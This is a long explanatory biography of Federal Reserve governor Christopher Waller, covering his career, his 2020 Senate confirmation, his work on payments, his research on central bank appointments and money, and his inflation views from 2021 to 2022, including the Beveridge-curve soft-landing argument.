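# Christopher Waller: economist, St. Louis Fed research director and Federal Reserve governor

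## From Washington State University to the Federal Reserve Board

Christopher J. Waller (born 1959) is an American economist and a member of the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System, the central bank of the United States. He taught at universities for about 25 years and then ran the research department of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. President Donald Trump picked him for the Board in 2019, and the Senate confirmed him in December 2020 by a single vote. He has voted on US interest rates ever since, and in 2025 he was on Trump's five-person shortlist to lead the Fed. It is unclear how far his economics explain his interest-rate votes and how far politics might.

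### How the Federal Reserve works

Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. In Brookings' *Fed Governor Christopher Waller* (2026), the transcript of a talk at the Washington think tank, Waller describes it as a compromise between people who saw the need for a central bank and people who distrusted such power in Washington or New York. The Board of Governors in Washington has seven members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. There are also twelve regional Reserve Banks. Each has a president, whom the bank's directors choose subject to the Board's approval. Most of the staff and money are in the regions. David Wessel, who chaired the talk, put the Reserve Banks' combined budget at $5.9 billion, more than five times the Board's.

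The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target range for the policy rate, known as the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight. It usually moves the range in steps of 25 basis points, or a quarter of a percentage point. All seven governors and all twelve Reserve Bank presidents take part in its discussions, but only twelve of them vote: the governors, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven presidents, who rotate yearly. Congress has given the committee a dual mandate of maximum employment and stable prices. (The statute also mentions moderate long-term interest rates, which get much less attention.) The two goals can conflict, because a higher policy rate discourages borrowing and spending, which holds down both prices and employment.

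A member who disagrees with the decision can dissent by voting against it, and the FOMC publishes the dissenter's name and preferred alternative. In a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, reproduced in Buyside Digest's *Fed Governor Christopher Waller with Bloomberg's Tom Keene at CFR (Full Q&A)*, Waller addressed the old complaint that the Fed votes 12–0 every time and suffers from groupthink. He said that if all 19 participants thought alike, the country would need only one of them, but that their public speeches show how much they differ.

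A full term as governor lasts fourteen years, and by law a president can remove a governor only for cause. These rules let the central bank set policy without instructions from elected officials, who may want low rates before an election even if inflation follows. The chair serves a separate four-year term in that role, also nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. A governor is therefore protected from losing the seat over an unwelcome vote, but one who wants to become chair still needs the president's nomination. This matters for Waller, who cast some of his most disputed votes while he was a candidate for chair.

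### The university years and St. Louis

Waller earned a bachelor's degree in economics from Bemidji State University in Minnesota in 1981, then a master's and a doctorate from Washington State University in 1984 and 1985. He joined Indiana University in 1985 and stayed until 1998, rising to associate professor. He directed the university's graduate studies in economics from 1992 to 1994, according to Federal Reserve History's official biography, *Christopher J. Waller*. In 1994–95 he was a visiting scholar at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and at Washington University in St. Louis.

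From 1998 to 2003 he held a chair in macroeconomics and monetary economics at the University of Kentucky and a research fellowship at the Center for European Integration Studies in Bonn. The fellowship suited his work on central bank design, since the first euro countries were then handing their monetary policy to a new common central bank. Notre Dame gave him the Gilbert F. Schaefer Chair of Economics in 2003. He went on leave in 2009 to become research director at the St. Louis Fed, and his Notre Dame post formally ended in 2011. By then he had published on monetary theory and the politics of central banking, including who should appoint central bankers.

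A Reserve Bank's research director manages a department of economists, but much of the job is preparing the bank's president for the FOMC. At his 2020 Senate hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Nominations of Judy Shelton and Christopher Waller* (2020), Waller said he had attended over 60 FOMC meetings in eleven years and had been the main policy adviser to his bank's president. The FOMC holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so he attended roughly seven in ten of them, though he had no vote. He told the senators he had also spent a good deal of time talking to people in the district about how monetary policy affected their lives and businesses.

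Waller still defends the regional banks' research on the national economy. At Brookings, a reporter asked whether the banks should give it up and concentrate on their own districts. Waller said no, comparing the idea to creating one university for ten states. He said each bank's president helps decide national policy and needs a staff to work on whatever questions come up.

Waller advised James Bullard, the St. Louis Fed's president, who in 2019 was arguing publicly for lower interest rates. At that year's June meeting, Bullard cast the only dissenting vote because he wanted a cut of 25 basis points and the committee left rates unchanged. President Trump was also repeatedly demanding cuts, and about two weeks later he announced that he would nominate Waller, Bullard's research director, to the Board. Reporters described Waller as a dove, meaning someone who leans toward lower rates. His position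 at the time was that the Fed had no reason to raise rates while inflation was low.

This probably helped him get the job. But a president who picks an economist because he already favors lower rates has not changed the economist's mind. The St. Louis Fed had reached its view before anyone offered Waller a seat, and that view had a clear economic basis in 2019, when inflation was below the Fed's 2 percent target. The events of 2019 don't show how he would behave once he and the White House had reasons to disagree.

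People also associate Waller's St. Louis years with FRED (Federal Reserve Economic Data), a free online database of economic statistics that the bank's research division runs. FRED dates from 1991, so Waller inherited it. He is credited with helping to turn it and the bank's economic education program into resources that people use well beyond the United States, though it is hard to judge from outside how much of that was his own doing. A sister database, ALFRED, keeps economic figures as they stood on particular past dates, before later revisions, which helps anyone who wants to judge an interest-rate vote by what the voter could have known.

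### The nomination, with Judy Shelton

On 2 July 2019, Trump announced on Twitter that he had chosen Waller and Judy Shelton for the Federal Reserve Board. Shelton, a writer on monetary affairs, had advised Trump and then represented the United States on the board of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. For decades she had praised the gold standard, under which a government promises to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. The Senate received the formal nominations in January 2020, and its Banking Committee heard both candidates together on 13 February.

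Senators directed most of their criticism at Shelton. Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the committee's senior Democrat, went through her writings on gold, deposit insurance and a common currency for North America, and accused her of dropping her preference for high interest rates once Trump wanted low ones. Robert Menendez of New Jersey told her she had missed 11 of 26 board meetings in her last job. She disputed his figures and said her attendance was closer to 70 percent. She also said she would not advocate a return to any earlier monetary system and fully supported deposit insurance. Doubts among Republicans were a more serious problem for her. Richard Shelby of Alabama called both nominees academically qualified but said some of Shelton's writings troubled him.

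Waller had a much easier morning. The chairman, Mike Crapo of Idaho, entered into the record a letter from over 100 economists who supported him. Even Brown, in his opening statement, described him as an economist with peer-reviewed work and added only that he wanted to hear how Waller would hold Wall Street accountable. Asked about gold, Waller said that a currency without metal behind it works well as long as the central bank manages it well, and that tying it to gold would add needless inefficiency. He said he had "lived and breathed" the subject of central bank independence for 35 years. His opening statement mentioned his research on how a central bank can answer to voters without giving up its independence, particularly the role of nomination and confirmation.

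Brown asked each nominee to pledge independence regardless of what Trump told them to do. Shelton gave the pledge explicitly and added that "no one tells me what to do." Waller promised to do what was best for the economy, judging by the data and the dual mandate, but didn't use the word "independent." It would be a stretch to call this evasion, since he had already told Crapo that data and not partisan influences should determine policy. His promise also has an advantage over hers because outsiders can check it. If he votes by the data and the mandate, his votes should change when the data do, whoever is president.

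In July 2020, the committee approved Shelton 13–12 on party lines and Waller 18–7. At least five of the twelve Democrats must have voted for Waller, since the committee had only thirteen Republicans.

On 17 November, two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election, the Senate voted 47–50 against ending debate on Shelton's nomination. Two Republicans were absent and a few others opposed her. The Republican majority soon narrowed further when Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, was sworn in, and Shelton never got a final vote. The Senate confirmed Waller by 48–47 on 3 December. FSInsight's *Senate Confirms Waller; Powell and Mnuchin Update Congress* (2020), an investor newsletter, reported a party-line vote in which Rand Paul of Kentucky was the only Republican to vote against him.

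Senators do not have to give reasons for a vote, so any explanation of why the December vote was so much closer than July's 18–7 is partly inference. The election explains the change better than any doubts Democrats may have had about Waller's views on bank regulation, since at least five of them had backed him in July. His seat had been empty since Sarah Bloom Raskin left it in 2014, and its term ran until 31 January 2030. If the Senate had waited seven weeks, Joe Biden could have filled it. In February, as InsuranceNewsNet's *GOP Senator* reported, the Wall Street political analyst Brian Gardner had written that the two picks would ensure a Republican majority at the Fed well into the next presidential term. By December, Democrats knew that confirming Waller would put an incoming Democratic president at a disadvantage, which had been only a possibility in July.

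Attendance also mattered, because five senators did not vote and the margin was one. Paul is a long-standing critic of the Federal Reserve itself, so his opposition is little evidence about this particular nominee. On this reading, the 48–47 vote is a poor measure of Waller's standing as an economist, though it does mean that he owed his seat entirely to one party. Jerome Powell, then the chair, swore him in by video link on 18 December.

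### Payments, the Reserve Banks and bank rules

Governors divide the Board's other business among themselves. Waller oversees the payment system, through which banks move money to one another, and since the fall of 2022 he has also led the Board's oversight of the Reserve Banks. At Brookings he said that cyberattacks keep him up at night, because if one shut down the Fed's payment system, the economy would stop completely.

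His main project in this role, which he describes as dull, is to bring the Reserve Banks' support functions under common leadership. He sorts the banks' work by whether geography matters to it. Research, bank supervision and contact with local business depend on the district. Payroll, procurement, human resources and information technology do not, but the twelve banks long ran most of these separately, and by custom no bank could be forced into a common decision. Waller wants one leader for each such function, with authority across all twelve banks. He would also like to move the work to cheaper cities, or contract some of it out where that saves money. He had no estimate of the savings.

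Wessel raised an objection he hears from the Reserve Banks, that without operations to run, each would shrink to a president and a dozen economists and struggle to attract good directors. Waller replied that he had never met a candidate for bank president who wanted to run human resources. That is probably true, but it doesn't address the concerns about attracting directors and whether the banks would remain viable institutions.

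Wessel also asked whether it was wise to talk of restructuring the Fed while the president and the Treasury were attacking it. Waller said his plan concerned only operations. He opposes reducing the number of Reserve Banks because that would mean fewer voices on the FOMC from the rest of the country. Asked about dismissing bank presidents for their views on interest rates, he said he would "absolutely be against it." By then Trump had passed him over for chair and nominated Kevin Warsh, so Waller was no longer risking a promotion. His answer is still useful evidence, because dismissing bank presidents is the most direct way a White House with allies on the Board could change the committee's votes.

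Waller judges new forms of money by a textbook test of whether private markets are failing at something that government could do better. Americans already pay electronically from their bank accounts, but a central bank digital currency (CBDC) would be an electronic dollar that the public could hold as a direct claim on the Fed, much like a banknote. Waller doubts that the United States needs one. His 2021 talk "CBDC: A Solution in Search of a Problem?" is in FRASER's *Statements and Speeches of Christopher J. Waller*, a collection in the St. Louis Fed's historical archive. In 2023 he still said he could not see which market failure in US payments a CBDC would fix.

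Stablecoins do better on his test. These are private digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and hold reserves to back the promise. In November 2024 he likened them to a "synthetic" currency that could make payments more efficient, but said their safety problems needed attention. The obvious problem is a run, in which holders lose faith in the reserves and all try to redeem their tokens at once.

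Both positions fit Trump's second-term policy, which rejects a Fed digital currency and favors stablecoins. But on the digital currency, at least, the politics moved toward Waller, who has been skeptical since 2021, when Trump was out of office and Biden had not yet ordered federal agencies to study the idea.

In 2023 the Fed and two other regulators issued guidance on how large banks should plan for the financial risks of climate change. Waller opposed it. He accepted that climate change is real but did not think it posed a serious risk to large banks. When the regulators withdrew the guidance in October 2025, his entire published statement was "Good riddance." That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that Waller was on the shortlist for Fed chair. Waller's opinion was already two years old and did not result from his candidacy. His candidacy may have influenced the tone of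 the statement, but there is no way to know whom he had in mind.

On artificial intelligence, Waller has told policymakers that they "must let the disruption occur" and trust the long-run benefits to exceed the short-run costs (American Banker, *Waller*). He was more guarded in a September 2026 talk on payments, saying that AI could improve efficiency and security but also pose new risks (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Waller sees transformative potential in AI payments*). Two days later, on 1 October, he returned to the St. Louis Fed for a conference on data, trust and AI, where he described a new protocol meant to ensure that AI agents interpret and source FRED figures accurately (Campbell, 2026, *Fed adapting data tools for AI bots*).

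## Research on who appoints central bankers and why money matters

Waller had been writing about the politics of central bank appointments for about thirty years when Trump nominated him to the Board. Much of his academic work is about how politicians choose central bankers and whether the method of choosing them can keep party politics out of monetary policy. Another large part is about why people use money at all.

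### Bargaining over a seat

In 1987 the economist Alberto Alesina set out a theory of "partisan business cycles," in which firms and workers who sign wage contracts before an election have to guess which party will win. If the party that tolerates more inflation wins, prices rise faster than the contracts allowed for, labor becomes cheaper for employers, and the economy booms for a while. If it loses, the opposite happens. An obvious remedy is to hand monetary policy to people who don't stand for election, though politicians choose those people, so the partisanship may move into the appointments.

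In *A Bargaining Model of Partisan Appointments to the Central Bank*, Waller (1992) treated each appointment as a bargain between the party that nominates and the opposition, which confirms or refuses. A refusal leaves the seat empty, but the opposition can fill it if it wins the next election. The wait for that election shortens as the president's term goes on.

Waller derived four results:

- The party in power appoints partisans early on and increasingly moderate people later.
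- Policy becomes more partisan if the president names the board's chair at the start of the presidential term instead of at the end.
- The confirming party never rejects a nominee.
- Longer board terms, relative to the time between elections, lead to more moderate appointees and less partisan policy.

Presidents in the model know whom the opposition will accept, so they never nominate anyone it would refuse. Confirmation hearings then look like a rubber stamp, even though the threat of refusal has already affected the president's choice. If the model is right, counting rejected nominees is a poor way to measure the Senate's influence.

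### A board with three seats

Waller later wrote that his 1992 model was best read as describing a single central banker. Committees are harder to analyze because a new member may have no immediate effect on policy but a large effect later. *Appointing the Median Voter of a Policy Board*, a 1998 working paper by Waller, addressed this problem, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published a later version as *Policy Boards and Policy Smoothing* (2000).

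Policy in the model is a number between 0 and 1, with party 0 preferring 0 and party 1 preferring 1. The board has three members who serve staggered three-period terms, so one seat opens each period. Everyone knows each member's preferred policy, which never changes, and nobody can remove a member. The board adopts the policy its median member prefers. If only two members are left, they set policy midway between their preferences, and if only one is left, that member decides. If the board is empty, control returns to the elected government. In the most partisan version, the party holding the presidency then sets policy at its own extreme.

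Suppose both sitting members are at 0.5. Party 1 holds the presidency and party 0 holds the Senate. A presidential election takes place every period, and each party has an even chance of winning the next one. The president nominates someone at 1. Confirming the nominee would leave policy at 0.5 today, since that is the median of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Rejecting the nominee would also leave it at 0.5, because the two sitting members agree, so party 0 loses nothing today by refusing.

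The difference comes next period, when one of the members at 0.5 retires. If the Senate has confirmed the nominee, the remaining members are at 0.5 and 1, and any newcomer between them becomes the median.

Either party can let the board run down by refusing to fill seats, so each must do at least as well from an appointment as it would from starting the shutdown now. Party 0 can compare two paths:

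- **Refuse now and keep refusing.** Policy is 0.5 today and 0.5 next period. In the period after that the board is empty, and the elected government chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5.
- **Confirm this nominee, then refuse everyone else.** Policy is 0.5 today. Next period the nominee and the remaining member split the difference. Waller's simulations give the newer member a weight of 0.4, which puts policy at 0.7. In the third period the nominee sits alone and sets it at 1.

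Suppose party 0 receives 1 minus the policy number each period, and values each period 0.9 times as much as the one before. Refusing is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5, or about 1.36. Confirming is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0, or 0.77, so party 0 refuses. Party 0 would refuse any nominee above 0.5 for the same reason, and party 1 would refuse any nominee below it. A president from either party would therefore nominate someone at 0.5.

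More generally, the board settles at the average policy that the elected government would have produced over the years, but without the swings. If party 1 wins 45 percent of presidential elections, policy settles at 0.45. In Waller's simulations, a board that starts far from this point reaches it in about 14 periods. Even before then, people can predict policy without guessing the election result, because both parties would appoint the same person.

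A constitutional rule could fix policy at the same number, but Waller objects that a rule ignores elections. With a board, the winner of the presidency still nominates members, which Waller counts as political accountability. That accountability is weak if the loser would have nominated the same person. Waller partly concedes this in his conclusion, where he says he has modeled only the costs of elections and that their benefits still need to be added.

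### When the assumptions fail

The stable result holds only if elections are frequent relative to board terms and each party's chance of winning stays constant. The parties must also be risk-neutral, meaning they care about average policy and not about how much it varies. Government must always be divided, with one party holding the White House and the other the Senate. Waller dropped these assumptions in turn and simulated the results. The standard deviation below measures how far policy typically strays from its average.

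| Setting in Waller's simulations | Standard deviation of policy |
|---|---|
| No board, election winner sets policy | 0.497 |
| Elections only every three periods | 0.121 |
| President's party has a 75% chance of keeping the office | 0.077 |
| Clearly risk-averse parties | 0.081 |
| One party controls both branches 2% of the time | 0.052 |
| One party controls both branches 20% of the time | 0.253 |

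When elections come only every three periods, a newly elected president will still be in office by the time the board is empty and control reverts. This makes the opposition's threat to refuse confirmation much weaker, so the president can get a partisan confirmed. In one simulated run, party 0 wins the presidency and appoints someone at 0.194. Policy moves only from 0.626 to 0.620 that period because the new member is not the median, but it drops to 0.407 in the next. Waller compares such early appointees to field position in sport because they make it easier for later appointees to shift policy.

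If voters tend to keep the president's party in office, that party can expect to still be in power if vacancies build up on the board, so it can again demand more partisan appointees. Longer board terms weaken this advantage because it is harder to predict who will hold power many years ahead.

Waller found the result for risk aversion surprising. Alesina had found that cautious parties compromise, but he assumed that they bargain cooperatively. In Waller's model, the president makes an offer that the opposition can only accept or reject. An opposition that fears the uncertainty of an empty board will accept a worse nominee to avoid it, and the president takes advantage of this.

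Unified government makes policy least stable. A party that controls both nomination and confirmation doesn't need the other party's support, so it appoints people at its own extreme, and two such appointments in a row give it the median of a three-seat board. Waller noted that one party held both the presidency and the Senate for half of the 44 years from 1952 to 1996, but his simulations stop at 20 percent of the time, where policy is already far less stable. He proposed longer terms and more seats, so that a party would have to hold complete control for many years to pack the board. This would help, but the simulations don't show how stable policy would be with unified government as common as it has been in the United States.

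### The evidence and the 2020 nominations

Mixon and Gibson (2002), in *The Timing of Partisan and Nonpartisan Appointments to the Central Bank*, tested Waller's timing prediction on appointments to the Board of Governors. They confirmed that presidents tend to choose partisans early in their four-year terms and nonpartisans later. However, a rival theory published by Thomas Havrilesky and John Gildea in 1992 makes the same prediction for different reasons, so the pattern alone cannot show which theory is right. Mixon and Gibson ran a further statistical test that they thought perhaps gave slightly more support to Waller's model. The evidence for his account of the bargaining is therefore modest, though the timing pattern looks fairly solid.

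Waller's own nomination doesn't fit his models neatly. His name and Judy Shelton's reached the Senate in the last year of a presidential term, when the 1992 model would predict moderates. But Republicans held both the presidency and the Senate, and in the 1998 model a party that faces no opposition majority appoints pure partisans whatever the date. Waller looks more like the moderate and Shelton more like the partisan. But Republican opponents helped sink her nomination, and Waller's models assume complete party discipline, so the episode mostly shows how much their predictions depend on that assumption.

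A president who can choose freely may also have reasons not to pick the closest ally. *Allies or commitment devices?* (2017) adds economic uncertainty to the bargaining between president and legislature. When uncertainty is very low, politicians in this model prefer very conservative central bankers, who are tougher on inflation than the politicians are, because appointing them makes a promise of low inflation believable. As uncertainty grows, politicians want someone closer to their own views. The typical appointee leans toward the politicians' preferences but is somewhat more conservative. Waller's scale from 0 to 1 does not include this motive.

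### Independence and accountability

At the St. Louis Fed, Waller applied similar reasoning to the Fed itself. Politicians who control the printing press can cut taxes and pay the government's bills with new money. In *Independence + Accountability* (2011), Waller argued that Congress restrained itself by creating an independent Fed. Elected politicians do not choose the Reserve Bank presidents, and the Fed earns its own income, so Congress cannot threaten its budget to get the policy it wants. The governors serve long, staggered terms, with one expiring every two years, so that a single U.S. president cannot appoint the whole Board.

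That last protection is weaker than it sounds. A president who serves eight years can fill four of the seven seats just by waiting for terms to expire, and Waller's model implies that a majority is enough to control the median. Early resignations, which the 1998 model leaves out, make this easier. The Reserve Bank presidents are probably the better safeguard, since they hold five of the FOMC's twelve votes.

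Waller was cautious about the evidence that central bank independence lowers inflation. He cited a 1993 comparison by Alesina and Lawrence Summers, who found lower average inflation in developed countries with more independent central banks. But he also noted that US inflation had slowed markedly even though the Fed had not become more independent since the 1980s on a standard legal index. The Fed scored 0.47 out of 1 on that index, compared with 0.83 for the European Central Bank. He concluded that independence may be necessary for good results but is not sufficient.

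He returned to the subject three months after joining the Board. Federal debt held by the public had passed 100 percent of annual output, and some observers expected the Fed to keep interest rates low to make the debt cheaper to service. Waller (2021), in *Treasury–Federal Reserve Cooperation and the Importance of Central Bank Independence*, called this expectation "simply wrong" and said that debt-service costs would never play a role in the committee's decisions. He drew on the research literature, including his own work, to defend long terms and a ban on removing central bankers for political reasons. He accepted that the Fed and the Treasury should cooperate on emergency lending in a crisis. As a warning, he cited the years after the Second World War, when the Treasury still controlled interest rates and kept them too low, and prices rose 41.8 percent between January 1946 and March 1951.

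This gives a clear standard for judging his later votes, but the theory behind it does not cover a governor who hopes to become chair. The model's board members have fixed preferences and want nothing more from the politicians who appointed them. Waller's 2011 argument that long terms free governors from worrying about reappointment does not cover this case either.

### Why people hold money

Waller's other main field is often called "money search," after early models in which people look for trading partners at random. Economists in this field explain why people hold money by studying the difficulties of trade that make it useful, instead of simply assuming that people want it. Barter is hard because the person who has what you want may not want what you have. Credit would get around this, but only if the seller can keep track of the buyer and make the buyer pay. When traders are anonymous,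 sellers want payment on the spot, and money provides it.

Bank credit requires records of who owes what, but if everyone had a complete record of everyone else's dealings, nobody would need money. *Money, Credit and Banking* (2005), by Berentsen, Camera and Waller, presents a model in which money and credit can exist together. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published the paper in 2007. EconPapers, an online index of economics research, lists 221 citations of the 2007 article, compared with 45 for Waller's 2000 paper on policy boards.

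Each period in the model has two markets. People decide how much cash to carry before they learn whether they will be buyers or sellers in the first market. Sellers then deposit the cash they don't need in banks, which lend it to buyers who want more. Banks keep records of loans and deposits, but nobody records the trades in goods, so buyers have to pay in cash. In the second market everyone can work, buy and sell, so borrowers can earn the money to repay their loans, and depositors collect their savings with interest.

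The gain from banking comes from the cost of carrying cash, which loses value through inflation and which impatient people would rather have spent already. Call this cost *k*. If money grows by a factor γ each period and people value the next period at a fraction β of this one, then *k* = (γ − β)/β. Let *n* be the share of people who become sellers, and let *g* be the proportion by which a buyer's benefit from one more unit of goods exceeds the cost of producing it. A positive *g* means that people are missing out on worthwhile trades. In equilibrium:

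- without banks, *k* = (1 − *n*) × *g*
- with banks, *k* = *g*

Suppose the carrying cost is 5 percent and half of all people become sellers. Without banks, cash is useful only to the half who end up buying, so people carry less of it and *g* is 10 percent. With banks, sellers earn 5 percent interest on their cash, so people carry more, trade expands, and *g* falls to 5 percent.

Berentsen and colleagues showed that the gain from banks comes from the interest paid to depositors, not from letting buyers spend more than they brought with them. Borrowers matter because they pay that interest. In equilibrium, a buyer is indifferent between borrowing and having carried the extra cash all along. As a check, they considered a government that taxes sellers a fixed amount and gives the cash to buyers. This relaxes the buyers' constraint just as a loan would, but it does not raise consumption, because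 people change how much money they carry and its value adjusts.

If banks can force customers to repay, they don't need to limit loans. The best policy is then to shrink the money supply until holding cash costs nothing, a policy known as the Friedman rule, after Milton Friedman. Banks then provide no added benefit, because people can protect themselves fully by carrying enough cash.

If banks cannot force repayment and can only shut defaulters out of the banking system for good, borrowers repay only when future access to a bank is worth more to them than the work of paying off the loan. With zero inflation, a defaulter loses little by relying on cash, so being shut out is a weak punishment and lending collapses. A little inflation erodes the value of cash and makes default less attractive. At low rates of inflation banks still have to ration credit, and higher inflation can improve welfare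 by easing the rationing. Above some threshold the rationing ends, and further inflation only does harm. The result depends on people being sufficiently patient and averse to risk, so it does not by itself justify any particular inflation target.

Many economists doubt that models of this kind matter for policy. The American Institute for Economic Research quotes former Fed governor Laurence Meyer as saying that money "plays no explicit role in today's consensus macro model." Michael Woodford built a standard graduate textbook around an economy with no cash, in which people trade on credit. One defense of leaving money out is that the stock of cash and bank reserves is small compared with total spending.

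Ricardo Lagos and Shengxing Zhang have replied that money can matter even when people hardly use it. The option of paying with money limits what lenders and other middlemen can charge for credit, so the value of money still affects the terms on which people trade. Similarly, in the 2007 model, the option of living on cash determines how much a bank can safely lend.

This is a good answer to the claim that money is irrelevant, but the banking model isn't a guide to Waller's votes. It has no unemployment or slow-moving prices, and its central bank sets the growth rate of money rather than a policy rate. The model's influence is easier to see in his doubts about a central bank digital currency, since a money-search economist starts by asking what problem in trade a form of money solves.

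## Inflation and the soft-landing argument, 2021–2024

Waller had been a governor for less than five months when inflation jumped. On 12 May 2021 the government reported that consumer prices had risen 4.2 percent over the year to April, more than forecasters had expected (Schneider and Saphir, 2021). The next day, in *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy*, Waller (2021) attributed the rise to six temporary factors: comparison with the unusually low prices of spring 2020, higher energy prices, household spending from stimulus checks, household spending from pandemic savings, shortages of parts, and shortages of workers. He expected inflation to stay above 2 percent through 2022 and then return to target.

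The FOMC had also promised in 2020 to let inflation run moderately above 2 percent after years below it, and to respond to actual inflation instead of forecasts. Waller called this the "Doubting Thomas" approach and advised patience. So he still favored low rates, as he had at St. Louis, although they now stood to benefit a different president, Joe Biden.

### From patience to half-point increases

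Even then he was less patient than most of his colleagues. In March 2021 he projected a first rate increase in the second half of 2022, while eleven others expected none until after 2023. The Fed was also buying $120 billion of bonds a month to hold down longer-term interest rates, and it wanted to wind down, or "taper," these purchases before raising the policy rate. In August 2021 Waller urged the committee to "go early and go fast" on the taper, starting in September if the next two jobs reports were strong. The second showed only 235,000 new jobs, against a forecast of 750,000, and the committee waited until November.

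By October, Waller had come to doubt his own reasoning. In *The Economic Outlook and a Cautionary Tale on "Idiosyncratic" Price Changes and Inflation*, Waller (2021) admitted that he was among those who had dismissed high inflation readings as the result of a few unusual price increases. He gave an example with three goods of equal weight. Each year a different good rises 5 percent and the other two rise 2 percent, so inflation is 3 percent every year. An economist who excludes the unusual price each time will report 2 percent and miss that inflation is above target. He still expected inflation to fall in 2022, but said that a more aggressive response might be necessary if it didn't.

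A month later, Metro reported, he wanted to double the pace of the taper in January and finish by April. The committee decided in December to finish by March. The table shows how his position changed with inflation and lists committee decisions, all of which he voted for.

| Waller's speech | Latest annual rise in consumer prices | What he argued for | FOMC decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2021 | 4.2% | Several more months of data | June: no change |
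| 19 October 2021 | 5.4% | Taper from November, ending by mid-2022 | November: taper begins |
| 17 December 2021 | 6.8% | Faster taper, rate increase soon after it ends | December: taper speeded up |
| 24 February 2022 | 7.5% | One percentage point by mid-year, perhaps half a point in March | March: up 25 basis points |
| 30 May 2022 | 8.3% | Half a point at each of "several meetings" | June: up 75 basis points |

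Waller's speeches are a better guide to his views than these votes. The Gulf Times noted in November 2021 that no governor had dissented on monetary policy since 2005, and Waller did not do so until 2025. In *Fighting Inflation with Rate Hikes and Balance Sheet Reduction*, Waller (2022) said that strong data would justify a half-point increase at the March 2022 meeting. The data were strong, but Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and he voted for a quarter point out of caution. James Bullard, his former boss, dissented in favor of half a point.

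The committee voted unanimously in May to raise rates by half a point, according to IMFS's *Fed Governor Christopher Waller does not rule out larger interest rate steps* (2022). At the end of that month, Waller told an audience in Frankfurt that he saw no point in stopping until inflation had fallen substantially (Sims, 2022). After June's increase of three-quarters of a point, Waller said in *Lessons Learned on Normalizing Monetary Policy* (2022) that he would support a similar increase in July if the data came in as he expected, and he went on to support it.

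Waller wanted low rates under Trump and steep increases under Biden, but inflation had risen from below target to about four times the target in between, and the whole committee had moved in the same direction. He also defended low rates for the first half of Biden's first year, which doesn't fit a cynical reading of his shift as partisan.

Waller (2021), in *A Hopeless and Imperative Endeavor*, called persistent inflation his biggest surprise of the pandemic. In February 2022 he said that he and others had underestimated both the supply constraints and how long they would last. Waller (2022), in *Reflections on Monetary Policy in 2021*, gave his fullest account that May, in response to the charge that the Fed had fallen behind. He accepted that if the committee had had the later data, it would have tapered faster and raised rates sooner. The main new information was about jobs. The government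 eventually added nearly 1.5 million to its first estimates of job growth since late summer 2021.

He also argued that the Fed had been less late than it looked. Its announcements had already pushed the two-year Treasury yield from about 0.25 to 0.75 percent by late December 2021, which he equated with two quarter-point increases. This is a fair point about how policy works but a weak defense, because inflation was near 7 percent by then and the committee went on to raise the policy rate by more than five percentage points.

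### The Beveridge curve

Waller disagreed with the many economists who thought, by the spring of 2022, that the Fed could only bring inflation down by causing a recession. He gave his reasons in Frankfurt in *Responding to High Inflation, with Some Thoughts on a Soft Landing* (Waller 2022). Two months later he and Andrew Figura, a Board economist, published a fuller version, *What does the Beveridge curve tell us about the likelihood of a soft landing?* (Figura and Waller 2022). It built the argument on the Beveridge curve, the relation between job vacancies and unemployment. The curve slopes downward because fewer people are out of work when employers have more openings.

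The derivation starts with the flows of people into and out of unemployment. Let *U* be the share of the labor force that is unemployed, so that 1 − *U* is employed. Each month a fraction *s* of employed people lose or leave their jobs and become unemployed (the separation rate), and a fraction *f* of unemployed people find work (the job-finding rate). Unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal:

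(1 − *U*) × *s* = *U* × *f*, which gives *U* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

The flows are large, so actual unemployment soon moves close to this steady level. Vacancies come in through *f*. An unemployed person finds work faster when there are more vacancies, *V*, for each person looking:

*f* = μ × (*V*/*U*)^σ

Here μ is matching efficiency, or how well job seekers suit the openings, and σ measures how strongly hiring responds to vacancies. Figura and Waller estimated μ at 0.27 and σ at 0.3 from US data for 2009 to 2019. At that value of σ, doubling vacancies per unemployed person raises the job-finding rate by only about 23 percent.

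In early 2022 the vacancy rate was about 7 percent, the highest on record. Figura and Waller asked what would happen if it fell to 4.6 percent, its level in the strong labor market before the pandemic, while separations stayed at 1.1 percent a month. Putting their estimates into the two formulas gives the first two rows below. The third row shows the result if the vacancy rate fell another 2.4 points.

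| Vacancy rate | Vacancies per unemployed person | Monthly job-finding rate | Steady unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | 2.27 | 34.5% | 3.09% |
| 4.6% | 1.25 | 28.9% | 3.67% |
| 2.2% | 0.45 | 21.2% | 4.94% |

The first fall in vacancies raises unemployment by 0.58 percentage points, and an equally large second fall raises it by 1.27. On a graph with vacancies on the vertical axis, the curve is therefore steep at the top and flatter lower down. When openings far outnumber job seekers, firms compete for the same few people, and a firm that withdraws an opening mostly makes another firm's opening easier to fill. The extra vacancies still push up wages, so removing them should slow wage growth without raising unemployment much.

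The unemployment rate in the first row is below the actual rate of 3.6 percent, but the argument depends on the change in the rate. Figura and Waller also tried less favorable assumptions. If matching was 20 percent worse than before the pandemic and σ was 0.45, unemployment would rise by 1.37 points, which would still leave it around 5 percent.

Layoffs are a bigger danger to the argument. If separations rose by 10 percent while vacancies fell, the predicted increase in unemployment would grow from 0.58 to 1.08 percentage points. If separations rose by 50 percent, as they did from 2007 to 2009, the increase would be 3.2 points. Layoffs also explain why the historical curve looks so flat. In past downturns they rose as vacancies fell, so a line through the old data mixes the two effects.

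Waller expected few layoffs because they hardly change outside recessions. On its own this argument is circular, because the question was whether there would be a recession. Figura and Waller argued more convincingly that a vacancy rate of 4.6 percent is still high by historical standards, and that employers who are still short of workers have little reason to lay off the ones they have.

### The case for a hard landing

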